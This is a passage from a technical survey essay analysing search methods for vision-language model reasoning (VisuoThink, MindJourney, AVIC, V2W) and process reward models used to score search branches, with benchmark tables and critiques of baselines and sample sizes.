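Some numbers elsewhere in the paper do not match these tables. The introduction gives VisuoThink's best Geomverse accuracy as 48.5%, but the highest figure in the main results is 28.9%, and a separate test with more candidates per step reached only 34.4%. An appendix lists the gains from search with the rows for Geometry3K and Geomverse swapped. The paragraph introducing that list also gives Claude's navigation gain as 25.1 points, while the list gives 15.5. The published ACL version has the same errors. The main tables are more reliable, since nearly all their percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems.

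### What changed along with the search

On tiling puzzles, look-ahead search accounts for most of GPT-4o's gain over chain-of-thought but little of Claude's. GPT-4o solved 1 puzzle with chain-of-thought, 23 with VisuoThink's tools and pictures, and 61 when search was added. Claude solved 1, 96 and 100 under the same three conditions.

The tables cover 17 model-task pairings. In ten of them, adding tools and pictures to chain-of-thought increased the number of solved problems more than adding search afterward did. Search added more in five, and two were ties. If the comparison starts from the best baseline instead of chain-of-thought, search made the larger contribution in ten pairings and VisuoThink's other changes did in six.

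Chain-of-thought also has to write the whole route without feedback on where its moves lead, a disadvantage unrelated to branching. VisuoThink gets this feedback from an executor, so it can use trial and error even without search. If a move hits an obstacle, it can read that the move failed and try another. In tiling, it can remove a piece it has already placed.

The baseline with the executor's text helps separate the effect of the messages from that of the pictures. Averaged over the three models, the messages raised tiling accuracy by 8.1 points over text sketches alone, while VisuoThink without search, which adds true pictures of the board, scored 34.7 points above the sketches. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that reliable pictures matter, but three quarters of the 34.7 points comes from Claude. The other two models gained only 6.7 and 2.5 points when true pictures replaced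 their own sketches. Some of the benefit may also come from removing bad drawings, since GPT-4's final sketches in the original study were right only about a quarter of the time. A version with the executor's messages and no drawing would have settled whether it does.

Without an executor, a model can only play its moves forward on its own copy of the map. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) shows how this can fail in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which copied a nine-by-nine maze as an eleven-by-eleven grid with misplaced walls. The maze had no route, but the model reported a 14-step route that passed through walls, and any rollout on the faulty copy would have appeared to succeed.

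The search also sampled its candidates at a temperature of 0.8, while every other method ran at 0. The temperature itself probably matters little. In *Groundbench* (2026), which tests how well models outline regions of an image, a Qwen model averaged 49.0, 48.9 and 48.5 at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. But sampling gives a model several different attempts to choose from, while a model at temperature 0 gets only one. The search study has no baseline that lets chain-of-thought or the tool-using line choose among several attempts.

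For navigation, that baseline means running VisuoThink without search several times at a temperature above zero and keeping a run that ends at the destination. With one run per map, GPT-4o solved 32.3% of the level-4 maps. If every map were equally hard and the runs were independent, at least one of three runs would succeed 69% of the time, more than the 61.3% solved with search. The real figure would be lower, because some maps are harder than others and the same mistakes would recur. But the search may use as many as 30 rollouts over ten steps, so three runs is a small number by comparison.

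Once a rollout reaches the destination, the executor has already confirmed a complete solution, so the program could stop and return it. On these tasks, much of the benefit of a rollout may come from giving the model another try at the whole puzzle.

The paper's own test of the step limit points the same way. It gives the share of navigation maps solved under different limits:

| Maximum steps | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
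|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 32.3 | 38.7 |
| 20 | 77.4 | 87.1 |
| 40 | 83.9 | 89.2 |

The results for a ten-step limit are identical to those for level 4 without search, so the whole test was presumably run on the level 4 maps. Without search and with a limit of 20 steps, GPT-4o solved 24 of the 31 maps and Claude solved 27. With search and a limit of ten, each solved 19. Raising the step limit without search therefore worked better than adding search, and it used far fewer model calls.

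The ten-step limit may also have favoured the search in the main comparison. A single line of reasoning uses up a step each time it makes a move into an obstacle. The search can test that move in a rollout, reject the candidate and still have the step available.

Wang and colleagues interpret the plateau after 20 steps differently. They argue that longer lines cannot solve the hardest maps, so methods such as rollout search are needed. That may be true, but testing it would require results for search with a limit of 20 or 40, which they did not report.

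The other gains are less certain because the test sets are small. *Position* (2025) argues that the usual error bars, based on the central limit theorem, are unsuitable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For 15 of 16 maps, such an error bar would run from 82% to 106%. A Bayesian interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, gives 71% to 99% for 15 of 16 and 57% to 93% for 13 of 16, assuming at the start that every success rate is equally likely. These ranges overlap so much that the level-3 gains of GPT-4o and Claude could easily be luck, but GPT-4o's rise from 23 to 61 tiling puzzles is unlikely to be.

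### Seeing the end state, or only a number

Search helped more on the spatial tasks than in geometry. The table shows the average gain in percentage points:

| Model | Navigation and tiling | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 15.0 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.4 | 3.7 |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to what the rollout shows the voting model. In navigation, the model can see whether the player is on the destination, which they call strong supervision. In geometry, it gets only a numerical answer, which they call weak supervision, and it can't tell whether an answer such as 48 is wrong unless it already has some idea of the correct area.

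The executor's feedback is also sound for rejection, which *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* defines as never discarding a partial line that could still succeed. The paper notes that learned scorers generally don't guarantee this. When an executor rejects a move that puts two pieces on the same square, it can't discard a valid tiling, because pieces in a valid tiling never overlap.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because navigation and geometry differ in many ways besides the end of the rollout. In geometry, all three candidates may often lead to wrong answers, and then even a perfect vote would not help. Claude also does not fit the pattern. It gained 3.3 points on tiling and 6.3 on Geometry3K, perhaps because it was already solving 80.7% of the tilings. Hiding the final map from the voting model in navigation would test the explanation directly,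 as would adding a check of the answer in geometry.

Seeing the true outcome of an action does not always help a model choose better. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment. The four tasks included FrozenLake, where a player crosses a grid without falling through the ice, and Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. With the copy available, average success over the four tasks fell for six models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

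GPT-5 did improve on FrozenLake, from 77% to 89%, and on Sokoban, from 6% to 14%. It used the simulator in only about a fifth of the FrozenLake games. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used it in two thirds of them and fell from 61% to 45%. When Qian and colleagues forced models to simulate before acting, average success dropped on every task.

The simulator was accurate, so the problems came from how the models used it. Models often got stuck in loops or kept replanning after a simulation. They also tended to simulate one idea to confirm it instead of comparing several. Qian and colleagues suggest that a model should propose several possibilities, simulate each and choose the one that best fits what it observes.

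VisuoThink's program already enforces something similar by requiring three candidate steps, simulating all of them and then having the model choose one. The model never has to decide when to simulate or when to stop. This may explain why accurate rollouts helped GPT-4o in VisuoThink but not on FrozenLake, though the two studies used different tasks and prompts.

### More candidates, worse results

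VisuoThink normally tries three candidates per step. On Geomverse, the team also tried one, five and seven. These are the numbers of problems solved out of 90, with percentages in brackets:

| Candidates per step | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 22 (24.4) | 24 (26.7) |
| 3 | 26 (28.9) | 25 (27.8) |
| 5 | 31 (34.4) | 22 (24.4) |
| 7 | 28 (31.1) | 18 (20.0) |

Wang and colleagues describe both curves as an inverted U, with accuracy rising and then falling as the tree gets wider. They attribute the fall to errors in the model's judgement of the candidates, which do more damage when there are more candidates to mix up. For Claude, the rise is only one more problem solved, and the fall is much clearer. With seven candidates, it solved six fewer problems than with no search. GPT-4o solved only three fewer problems with seven candidates than with five, and still did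 better than with no search.

*Look Ahead* (2026) found a similar drop when it increased the number of lines kept in a beam search, which chose the movements of a robot pushing an object into position. With eight candidates per node, the robot succeeded in 9 of 50 episodes when the search kept two or four lines, and in 5 when it kept eight. Raising the number of candidates per node, the setting that VisuoThink varied, made almost no difference. When the search kept two lines, the robot succeeded in 8 episodes with two candidates and in 9 with four or eight.

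The best width in VisuoThink depended on the model. Of the four widths tested, Claude did best with three candidates, the setting in the main experiments. GPT-4o would have gained twice as much from search with five candidates as with three, but choosing the width from these results would mean tuning the method on the problems used to test it.

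## Searching through imagined viewpoints

An executor can redraw a maze but not a photograph of a kitchen. If a question asks what would be on the left after walking to the sink, a search can use a world model to render the likely view from the sink. Each branch is then a camera movement, and each visual step is a rendered view that may be wrong.

The best-known search of this kind is MindJourney, which Yang, Liu and colleagues published in July 2025 in *Test-Time Scaling with World Models for Spatial Reasoning*. They used two world models, the publicly available generator Stable Virtual Camera and their own Search World Model, which they trained on simulated walks through buildings and on real indoor and outdoor videos. Each model takes a photograph and a camera path and returns a short video along that path.

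### Nine views from each position

MindJourney has three primitive actions: move forward 0.25 metres, turn left 9 degrees and turn right 9 degrees. From each camera position, it tries each action repeated up to $k$ times, which gives at most $3k$ candidate views. With the paper's setting of $k = 3$, there are nine views: three distances forward, three angles to the left and three to the right. One video shows all three repetitions of an action, so the nine views take three videos.

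The program runs a beam search that keeps two positions at each of three levels:

1. The world model renders the candidate views from each position in the beam. The program skips movements that undo the previous one, such as a right turn after a left turn.
2. A vision-language model reads the question and gives each view two scores from 0 to 9. The exploration score rates how useful it would be to continue from there, and the helpfulness score rates how useful the view is for answering now.
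3. The program drops views that score below 8. Of the rest, the two with the best exploration scores form the next beam, and those with the best helpfulness scores go into a store.
4. After the last level, the model receives the question, the original image and the stored views, each with a description of the movement that led to it, and answers once.

The first level has up to 9 candidates and the other two have up to 18 each, so the search needs at most 45 views from 15 videos per question. Using two scores allows the search to pass through an uninformative view, such as a doorway, to reach a room that might help answer the question.

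In VReST, the winning branch contains the answer, whereas MindJourney's tree only collects evidence and the model writes its answer afterwards. A bad view therefore doesn't lead later steps into error the way a false sentence does. But if that view is saved as evidence, the model will have it in context when it answers.

### Results on SAT-Real

The main test was SAT-Real, a set of 150 questions about real photographs that experts annotated for the benchmark paper *SAT* (2024). The questions cover camera motion, object motion, the consequences of an action, aiming at a goal, and other perspectives. The table gives accuracy in percent for all the questions and for those on object motion:

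| Model | World model | All, without views | All, with MindJourney | Object motion, without views | Object motion, with MindJourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Search World Model | 60.3 | 68.0 | 85.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | Stable Virtual Camera | 60.3 | 69.3 | 85.0 | 60.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Search World Model | 67.3 | 82.6 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| InternVL3-14B | Search World Model | 59.3 | 65.3 | 69.5 | 69.6 |
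| o1 | Search World Model | 74.6 | 84.7 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| o1 | Stable Virtual Camera | 74.6 | 77.3 | 82.6 | 65.2 |

GPT-4.1 answered 23 more questions correctly. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 answered 15 more correctly with one world model and 4 more with the other. To save money, the team used GPT-4o to run the search for o1, which only answered the questions.

Most of these comparisons use direct answers as the baseline, not chain-of-thought. The prompt without views called for only the exact answer, while the prompt with views allowed a little reasoning. Because o1 reasons before answering with either prompt, its results come closest to a comparison with chain-of-thought.

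The gain for GPT-4.1 also depends on which baseline is right. *When and How Much to Imagine* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.0% for GPT-4.1 without imagined views on the same benchmark. Against that baseline, MindJourney's 82.6% would be a gain of 8.6 points instead of 15.3.

Much of GPT-4.1's gain also depended on the text describing the movements. When Yang and colleagues removed these descriptions but kept the views, its accuracy fell from 82.6% to 73.0%. If a question asks which way the camera turned between two photographs, a rendered view that resembles the second photograph is far more useful with the label "turn left 27 degrees". For GPT-4o, removing the descriptions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

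Searching deeper did not always improve accuracy. With GPT-4o and the Search World Model, accuracy on SAT-Real peaked at two levels and fell slightly at three. On simulated indoor scenes, which are closer to the world model's training data, accuracy was still rising at three levels. Yang and colleagues conclude that the renderings get worse as the camera moves away from the original photograph. In their examples of errors, the camera moves too far or not far enough, the horizon tilts, surfaces hidden in the photograph come out distorted, and one dog is rendered without its body.

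Sometimes the vision-language model made a mistake even though the rendering was good. For a question about a garbage can, the most informative view came after a 9-degree left turn, because it showed the can. The scorer left this view out of the store, and the final answer was wrong.

### Choosing views at random

*Probing the effectiveness of World Models for Spatial Reasoning through Test-time Scaling* (Jha, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) tested MindJourney's helpfulness scores by replacing them with a random choice of views. The tests used InternVL3-14B with Stable Virtual Camera and stored between one and four views. In a search one level deep, random views gave 63.3% to 66.0% on SAT-Real, and views chosen by score gave 63.3% to 67.3%. The scores helped more at two levels, where views chosen by score averaged 66.8% and random views averaged 61.7%.

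The apparent gain of more than 20 points from random views over no views in this study depends on a doubtful baseline. Jha and colleagues measured InternVL3-14B alone at 41.3%, which is worse than guessing on questions they describe as having two options. Yang and colleagues measured the same model at 59.3%. Random views at one level score 4 to 7 points above that figure.

The scores were also biased toward left turns, which made up about half of the movements that MindJourney selected. On 162 questions from MMSI-Bench, a harder benchmark with four options per question, no method of choosing views consistently improved accuracy, which ranged from 25.9% to 35.8%, compared with 27.2% without views. Jha and colleagues suspect that the renderings lose the fine details these questions depend on.

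### Why object motion got worse

MindJourney lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on object motion from 85.0% to 69.6% with one world model and to 60.9% with the other. This may be because the renderer moves the camera through a frozen scene. One SAT-Real question is whether any object visible in two frames moved between them. MindJourney generates its views from a single image, so they cannot show what changed between the frames. A rendering error that shifts a chair could also look like motion.

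Some results support this. In the experiment by Jha and colleagues, random views lowered InternVL3-14B's object-motion score in all eight settings, although they raised its overall score. On the simulated scenes, MindJourney reduced the same model's object-motion accuracy from 85.9% to 62.0%. There were probably about 90 of these questions, based on the percentages.

But a frozen scene can't be the whole explanation. MindJourney slightly improved GPT-4.1's object-motion scores on both real and simulated images. Yu and colleagues' system, AVIC, provides a more direct test because it decides for each question whether to render any views. With GPT-4o making that decision, AVIC rendered no views for object-motion questions, yet it scored only 69.6% on them. A trained version rendered views for 91% of these questions and scored 82.6%.

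The 85.0% baseline may be part of the problem. Jha and colleagues' percentages imply that SAT-Real has only 23 object-motion questions, so the fall to 69.6% amounts to three or four questions and the fall to 60.9% to five or six. No whole number of correct answers out of 23 gives 85.0%, so that figure may come from a different procedure, such as averaging several runs. Such scores can also vary widely between studies. On simulated object-motion questions, *SAT* reports 33.2% for GPT-4o, while Yang and colleagues report 86.8%.

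Views of a frozen scene probably help little with these questions and sometimes hurt, but the size of GPT-4o's drop is not reliable evidence of how much they hurt.

### When rendering is worth it

Yu and colleagues first tested a system that renders views for every SAT-Real question. In 54% of cases the model was already right without them, and in 14% the views led to a correct answer. Overall accuracy rose from 62.0% to 66.6%, but the system took about 30 times as long to run. Using the views only where they helped would have raised accuracy to 75.3%.

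The views corrected about 20 wrong answers and made about 13 right ones wrong, for a net gain of 7. The paper classes the remaining third of cases as misleading, but in most of those the model was wrong with or without the views. In one misleading example, a white table that mattered to the question was missing from the rendered view.

AVIC replaces the tree with complete camera paths. A policy model looks at the image and the question, and either skips rendering or writes a plan of up to six small camera movements. AVIC samples five of these replies and takes a majority vote on whether to render. If the majority favors rendering, the world model renders every sampled plan. A scorer rates each whole path from 0 to 9, and the answering model receives the views from the highest-rated one.

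With $I$ for the original image, $q$ for the question and $I_{\pi}$ for the views along plan $\pi$, the choice is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} V(I, q, I_{\pi})$$

where $V$ is the scorer. Since the program never extends or abandons a partial path, this is best-of-N over camera paths rather than a tree search. Scoring whole paths lets the scorer judge the views as a sequence, while MindJourney gives every view its own score.

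The prompted version needs a capable policy model. With the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B making the decisions, it did worse than MindJourney for two of four answering models. Yu and colleagues therefore trained that model by reinforcement learning, and call the result AVIC-R. No one knows the best camera path for each training question, so the reward depends mainly on whether a fixed GPT-4o answers correctly with the resulting views:

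$$r = \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}} - 0.1\,|\pi| - 0.5\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{wrong skip}} - 0.5\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{unreadable}}$$

Here $|\pi|$ is the number of movements. A correct answer receives a reward of 1.0 without rendering and 0.7 after three movements. A wrong answer receives −0.5 without rendering and −0.3 after three movements. The policy model makes 16 attempts at each question, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

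Training needed a penalty for wrong skips. Without it, a wrong skip was penalized less than any other mistake, and the trained model skipped too often. Accuracy with GPT-4o was 62.7% without the penalty and 77.3% with a penalty of 0.5. Doubling the penalty to 1.0 reduced accuracy to 67.2%.

### Fewer renderings, but not always fewer tokens

The next table compares the methods on SAT-Real, with Stable Virtual Camera as the world model. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, with thousands of tokens per question in brackets.

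| Answering model | No views | MindJourney | AVIC | AVIC-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 59.3 (0.2) | 66.7 (2.5) | 68.0 (2.0) | 69.3 (4.8) |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 (0.9) | 69.3 (26.0) | 69.3 (9.5) | 77.3 (5.4) |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.0 (0.7) | 77.3 (67.1) | 79.3 (7.6) | 80.0 (5.2) |
| o1 | 74.6 (1.4) | 77.3 (39.4) | 85.3 (14.6) | 80.0 (6.1) |

MindJourney called the world model an average of 12.34 times per question, compared with 0.64 for AVIC with InternVL3-14B, 1.28 for AVIC with o1, and 3.03 for AVIC-R. Token use fell sharply for the three OpenAI models. With InternVL3-14B, however, AVIC used only a fifth fewer tokens than MindJourney, and AVIC-R used almost twice as many as MindJourney, presumably because the policy model writes five plans for every question.

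Rendering takes most of the time. With GPT-4.1, MindJourney needed 178 seconds per question, 163 of them for the world model. AVIC needed 29 seconds, and a direct answer took 4.

AVIC-R is the most accurate method for three of the four answering models, but it rendered views for 92% of the questions, even though the earlier diagnosis found that 54% needed none. Only about half of its decisions to render improved the answer. It renders fewer views than MindJourney, an average of 3.6 per question against 8.9, mostly because its plans are short.

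A fixed limit on rendered views worked about as well for GPT-4.1. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 76% with one view per question and to 80% with two, the same as AVIC-R. Adding more views didn't help further and eventually lowered accuracy. Showing the model fewer rendered views may therefore be the simplest way to improve on MindJourney.

Better decisions about when to render and which path to use could still make AVIC-R much more accurate. With GPT-4o, using the known answers to decide when to render would have raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 88.0%. Also picking the best of its sampled paths would have raised it to 95.3%.

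The smaller differences in this study are uncertain. The paper reports both 69.3% and 77.3% for what appears to be the same setup, with GPT-4o as policy model, scorer and answering model. That gap of 12 questions is as large as AVIC-R's lead over MindJourney with GPT-4o. Replacing Stable Virtual Camera with Cosmos, a less stable renderer, also lowered AVIC's accuracy with o1 from 85.3% to 77.3%.

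### True views and a newer model

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Representing the Unseen*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on scanned buildings, where a program can render the true view from any position. In 622 of the questions, the model saw one starting view, read a description of a walk, and answered a question about the place where the walk ended.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting view only | 57.2 |
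| With the true final view | 66.1 |
| With a generated final view | 54.7 |
| MindJourney | 58.4 |
| AVIC | 55.1 |
| GEARS | 61.4 |

The score rose when the model was given the true view but fell with the generated one, so a better renderer could have added up to 11.4 points. Part of the error was in the camera placement, which was typically off by 1.4 metres and 14 degrees.

On one type of question, which asked for the farthest object, adding even the true final view lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 68.4% to 58.2%. An accurate image can evidently mislead a model, perhaps because it leaves out objects that were visible at the start.

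Compared with using the starting view alone, MindJourney answered about seven more questions correctly, and AVIC about thirteen fewer. Both may have been unable to reach the right place, because the median walk was 4.2 metres, while MindJourney's published settings stop the camera after eight movements, or 2 metres, and AVIC's stop it after six, or 1.5 metres.

Generated views helped much more when the camera position was between photographs. In 300 further questions, the model had to combine two or three views of a scene. Adding one generated view raised accuracy from 68.0% to 76.0%, about the same as adding the true view. MindJourney's search reached 71.0%, so one view from a well-chosen position was better than a search through many.

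In GEARS, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, the model answers once with the generated view and once without it. If the answers match, the program returns that answer. If they differ, the model chooses which evidence to rely on, such as the starting view alone, a panorama or a map from above, and answers again. The prompt for this choice includes advice for each type of question, and the advice closely follows the results on this same benchmark. The score of 61.4% may therefore overstate how well GEARS would do on new kinds of questions.

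### Exploring along a single line

*From Views to Worlds* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) keeps the camera movements but drops the branching. Its system, V2W, first reconstructs a 3D scene from several photographs and labels the objects in it. The vision-language model then explores the scene by calling functions. It can turn, move or zoom the camera to get a rendered view, or use text queries to find which objects are visible and how two camera positions relate.

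The model makes up to three calls, one at a time, before it answers, and the program adds each result to a single history. The program never compares alternative movements or discards a result, so V2W is an interactive chain rather than a tree search. V2W compares alternative paths only during training, when reinforcement learning rewards the more successful ones.

Tian and colleagues also ran the direct comparison with chain-of-thought that the MindJourney study lacks. They used MindCube-Tiny, a set of 1,050 questions about the layout of a scene seen in a few photographs. These are the results in percent without any training:

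| Model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | V2W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.5 | 29.1 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.6 | 38.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.3 | 45.4 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.7 | 45.9 | 55.4 |

V2W beat chain-of-thought by 9.5 to 14.7 points. On the 200 rotation questions, its advantage was smaller for three of the four models. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 49.5% with either method, and Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly better with chain-of-thought. For Qwen3.5-9B, V2W's advantage rose to 16 points.

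Text improved accuracy more than the rendered views did. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the views alone raised accuracy from 30.6% to 39.0%, while the text alone raised it to 46.8%. Similarly, GPT-4.1 lost most of its gain in MindJourney when the views came without descriptions of the movements. Models seem to have trouble working out a view's position from the image alone.

After training on MindCube's own training questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 90.8% with V2W. The same two-stage training without access to the 3D scene gave 74.8%. About 40 of the 56 points gained over the untrained model's direct answers therefore came with training alone, and exploring the scene added the other 16.

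The trained system takes 6.9 seconds per question, including 4.6 seconds to build the scene and a third of a second to render all the views. A tree search could reuse the same scene on every branch, so most of the added time would come from the model's replies rather than from rendering, which takes up most of MindJourney's running time.

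## Scoring branches, and how a wrong score misleads the search

In MindJourney's garbage-can example, the renderer produced a useful view, but the scorer left it out. Any search that discards branches can fail this way. How often this happens depends on where the scores come from, and especially on whether the scorer makes the same mistakes as the policy model.

### Where the score comes from

In their survey of tree search, Wei and colleagues separate scorers that rate each step from those that rate only the finished answer, and trained scorers from policy models that rate their own work. With images, it also matters what the scorer can see:

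| Scorer | What it sees | Errors it shares with the policy model |
|---|---|---|
| True end state from an executor | The state under the rules | None, unless a model has to read the final picture |
| The model's own vote or "Yes" probability | The same visual tokens as the policy model | Misread images and faulty habits of reasoning |
| Repeated yes-or-no checks by the same model | The same visual tokens again | The same errors, minus some random variation |
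| Trained process reward model | The image, through its own network | Misreadings common to similar networks |

Using an executor to check moves in a maze avoids errors in reading the walls, but doesn't show whether a legal move is good until a rollout reaches the end. A process reward model can score the move immediately, although its training labels may introduce other errors.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, found that a model gained little from scoring its own solutions. The open model InternVL2.5-8B averaged 32.8% on seven sets of mostly mathematical questions with images. Choosing at random among eight of its solutions gave 33.0%, and using the model itself to score them gave 33.2%. Using the much larger InternVL2.5-78B as the scorer gave 34.2%, while a process reward model with 8 billion parameters gave 41.1%. The untrained scorers rated most steps as correct, so most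 solutions got similar scores.

A search that scores single steps can be less accurate than no search. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* reports a test in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed several steps at a time, rated them and kept one. Accuracy was lower than without search on all four test sets, falling from 48.0% to 45.5% on the visual puzzles of PuzzleVQA, for example. VReST also has the model rate its own steps, but it improved accuracy, perhaps because it also compares completed reasoning paths and because it uses the probability of a "Yes" as the score, which can separate two steps that would both pass a yes-or-no check.

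Repeating a check, as Lin and colleagues did, removes only the random part of the error. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated verdicts on one candidate are not independent. If a model approves a false claim 90% of the time and a true but oddly worded one 70% of the time, a hundred checks will rank the false claim first more reliably than one check.

### Why more branches can hurt

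Widening a search can make it less accurate. Suppose each candidate step independently has a 0.4 probability of being right and scoring 0.8, a 0.5 probability of being plainly wrong and scoring 0.3, and a 0.1 probability of being convincingly wrong and scoring 0.95.

The program samples $k$ candidates and takes the one with the top score. It picks a right one if there are no convincing errors, unless all the candidates are plainly wrong:

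$$P(\text{right pick}) = 0.9^k - 0.5^k$$

The table gives this probability in percent, along with the results of four changes to the setup:

| Candidates | Top score | Top score, no convincing errors | Random pick among scores above 0.5 | Vote, wrong answers all differ | Vote, wrong answers all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 56 | 64 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 78 | 70 | 50 | 35 |
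| 4 | 59 | 87 | 75 | 61 | 35 |
| 5 | 56 | 92 | 78 | 71 | 32 |
| 10 | 35 | 99 | 80 | 96 | 27 |

I made up these probabilities to illustrate the mechanism. Two or three candidates help mainly because at least one is likely to be right. With ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one is convincingly wrong, and one is enough to make the search choose wrongly, so the result is worse than with a single candidate. Claude's results in VisuoThink also rose slightly and then fell as the tree got wider, but that study did not measure how often wrong candidates looked convincing.

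If the convincing errors scored 0.3 like the other wrong steps, every extra candidate would help. If plainly wrong steps replaced half of the convincing errors, the best width would shift to four or five candidates, with a success rate of 72%.

The same scores do much less harm when the program uses them only to reject candidates. If it picks at random among the candidates scoring above 0.5, accuracy levels off at 80% as candidates are added, because four fifths of those candidates are right. Voting among ten candidates is more accurate still if the wrong answers differ from one another. If the wrong answers are all the same, as on a yes-or-no question, voting gets steadily worse as candidates are added. Voting works better on complete lines of reasoning than on single steps, which rarely match word for word.

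### Training a scorer on images

Training a process reward model requires many solutions in which each step is labelled correct or incorrect. Paying people to label them is expensive, so Wang, Gao and colleagues used rollouts instead. They sampled four solutions per question, split each into at most twelve steps, and had a model write 16 continuations from every step. They labelled a step correct if at least one continuation reached the known answer. This produced about two million labelled steps, a tenth of them labelled as incorrect. Their process reward model, VisualPRM, learns from these labels to predict "+" after a correct step and "−" after an incorrect one.

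The labelling rule is lenient because, on a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 blind guesses will include the right answer 99% of the time, regardless of the step being labelled. Even so, a stricter threshold made VisualPRM worse. Wan and colleagues describe Athena-PRM as using labels on which a strong and a weak model agree after each completes the solution. A strong model can reach the right answer despite a bad step, and a weak model can fail despite a good one, so a label is more trustworthy when the two agree.

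The training labels for Qwen-VL-PRM came from a judge model instead. GPT-4.1 wrote solutions that first describe the image and then reason, and the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, labelled each step. Perception errors made up 86% of the wrong steps, and reasoning errors made up 14%. For solutions that contained an error, the judge's labels agreed with rollout labels only about 20% of the time, and training on the judge's labels produced a better scorer than training on rollout labels.

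Keeping perception errors in the training data was essential. The test used 1,000 correct descriptions of puzzles and 1,000 copies in which GPT-4.1 had changed one small detail. Scorers trained without perception errors got 33.3, the same as a scorer that approves everything. With those errors included, the 3-billion-parameter version got 66.8 and the 7-billion-parameter version got 70.3.

Rollout labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a scorer's error into two parts. Let $r$ be its score for a partial solution, $q_1$ the chance that the labelling model finishes it correctly, and $q_2$ the same chance for the model that runs in the search:

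$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

The first part of the scorer's error is ordinary prediction error, which was much larger on Geometry3K when the team left that set out of training than on a set the scorer had trained on. The second part raises scores when the labelling model is stronger than the model doing the search, so the scorer overrates steps that the weaker model can't finish. The team confirmed this with the small InternVL2.5-2B. Raising every candidate's score by the same amount would not change the ranking, so the harm comes from steps that only a stronger model could use.

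The BayesianPRM scorer makes several predictions for each step and gives more weight to those that have proved reliable on similar steps. It then shifts weight towards the lower predictions. This cut the average gap between predicted and actual success rates from 26 to 19 points.

### How well scorers find wrong steps

The usual test for step scorers is VisualProcessBench, which Wang, Gao and colleagues built from 2,866 problems in five benchmarks. Four models from 2024 wrote the solutions, and people with university degrees labelled 16,585 of the 26,950 steps correct, 7,691 incorrect and the rest neutral. A scorer has to find every wrong step, because newer models sometimes correct a mistake and continue properly.

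The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. Each F1 score combines precision, the share of steps assigned to a class that belong in it, and recall, the share of steps belonging to that class that the scorer finds. By my calculation, approving every step would score 41.

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, repeated the test with newer models and their own scorer, EVPV-PRM:

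| Scorer | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 48.0 | – |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 52.6 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | – | 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 67.1 |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | – | 58.6 |
| TIM-PRM-8B | – | 61.7 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| EVPV-PRM (7B) | – | 67.5 |

The two models that both studies tested without special training scored three to four points lower in the second, so small gaps between the columns mean little. InternVL2.5-8B had an F1 of 76.8 for correct steps and 19.2 for incorrect ones, so it rarely rejected a step. Among trained scorers, size is a poor predictor of performance. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen-VL-PRM scored 61.9, higher than the larger version.

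Even the best of these scorers leaves many errors in the tree. A scorer that caught 55% of the wrong steps and rejected 20% of the right ones would get about 68. The strongest general model in the table dates from 2025, so the newest models may do better.

### Finding errors and choosing answers

A scorer that finds more wrong steps does not always pick better answers. When the scorer chooses among eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B, the plain average over six benchmarks rises from 36.7% for a single solution to 45.1% with VisualPRM and 46.4% with EVPV-PRM. EVPV-PRM did better on four of the six benchmarks, but on MathVerse problems with all the information in the picture, it scored 29.5% and VisualPRM scored 35.8%.

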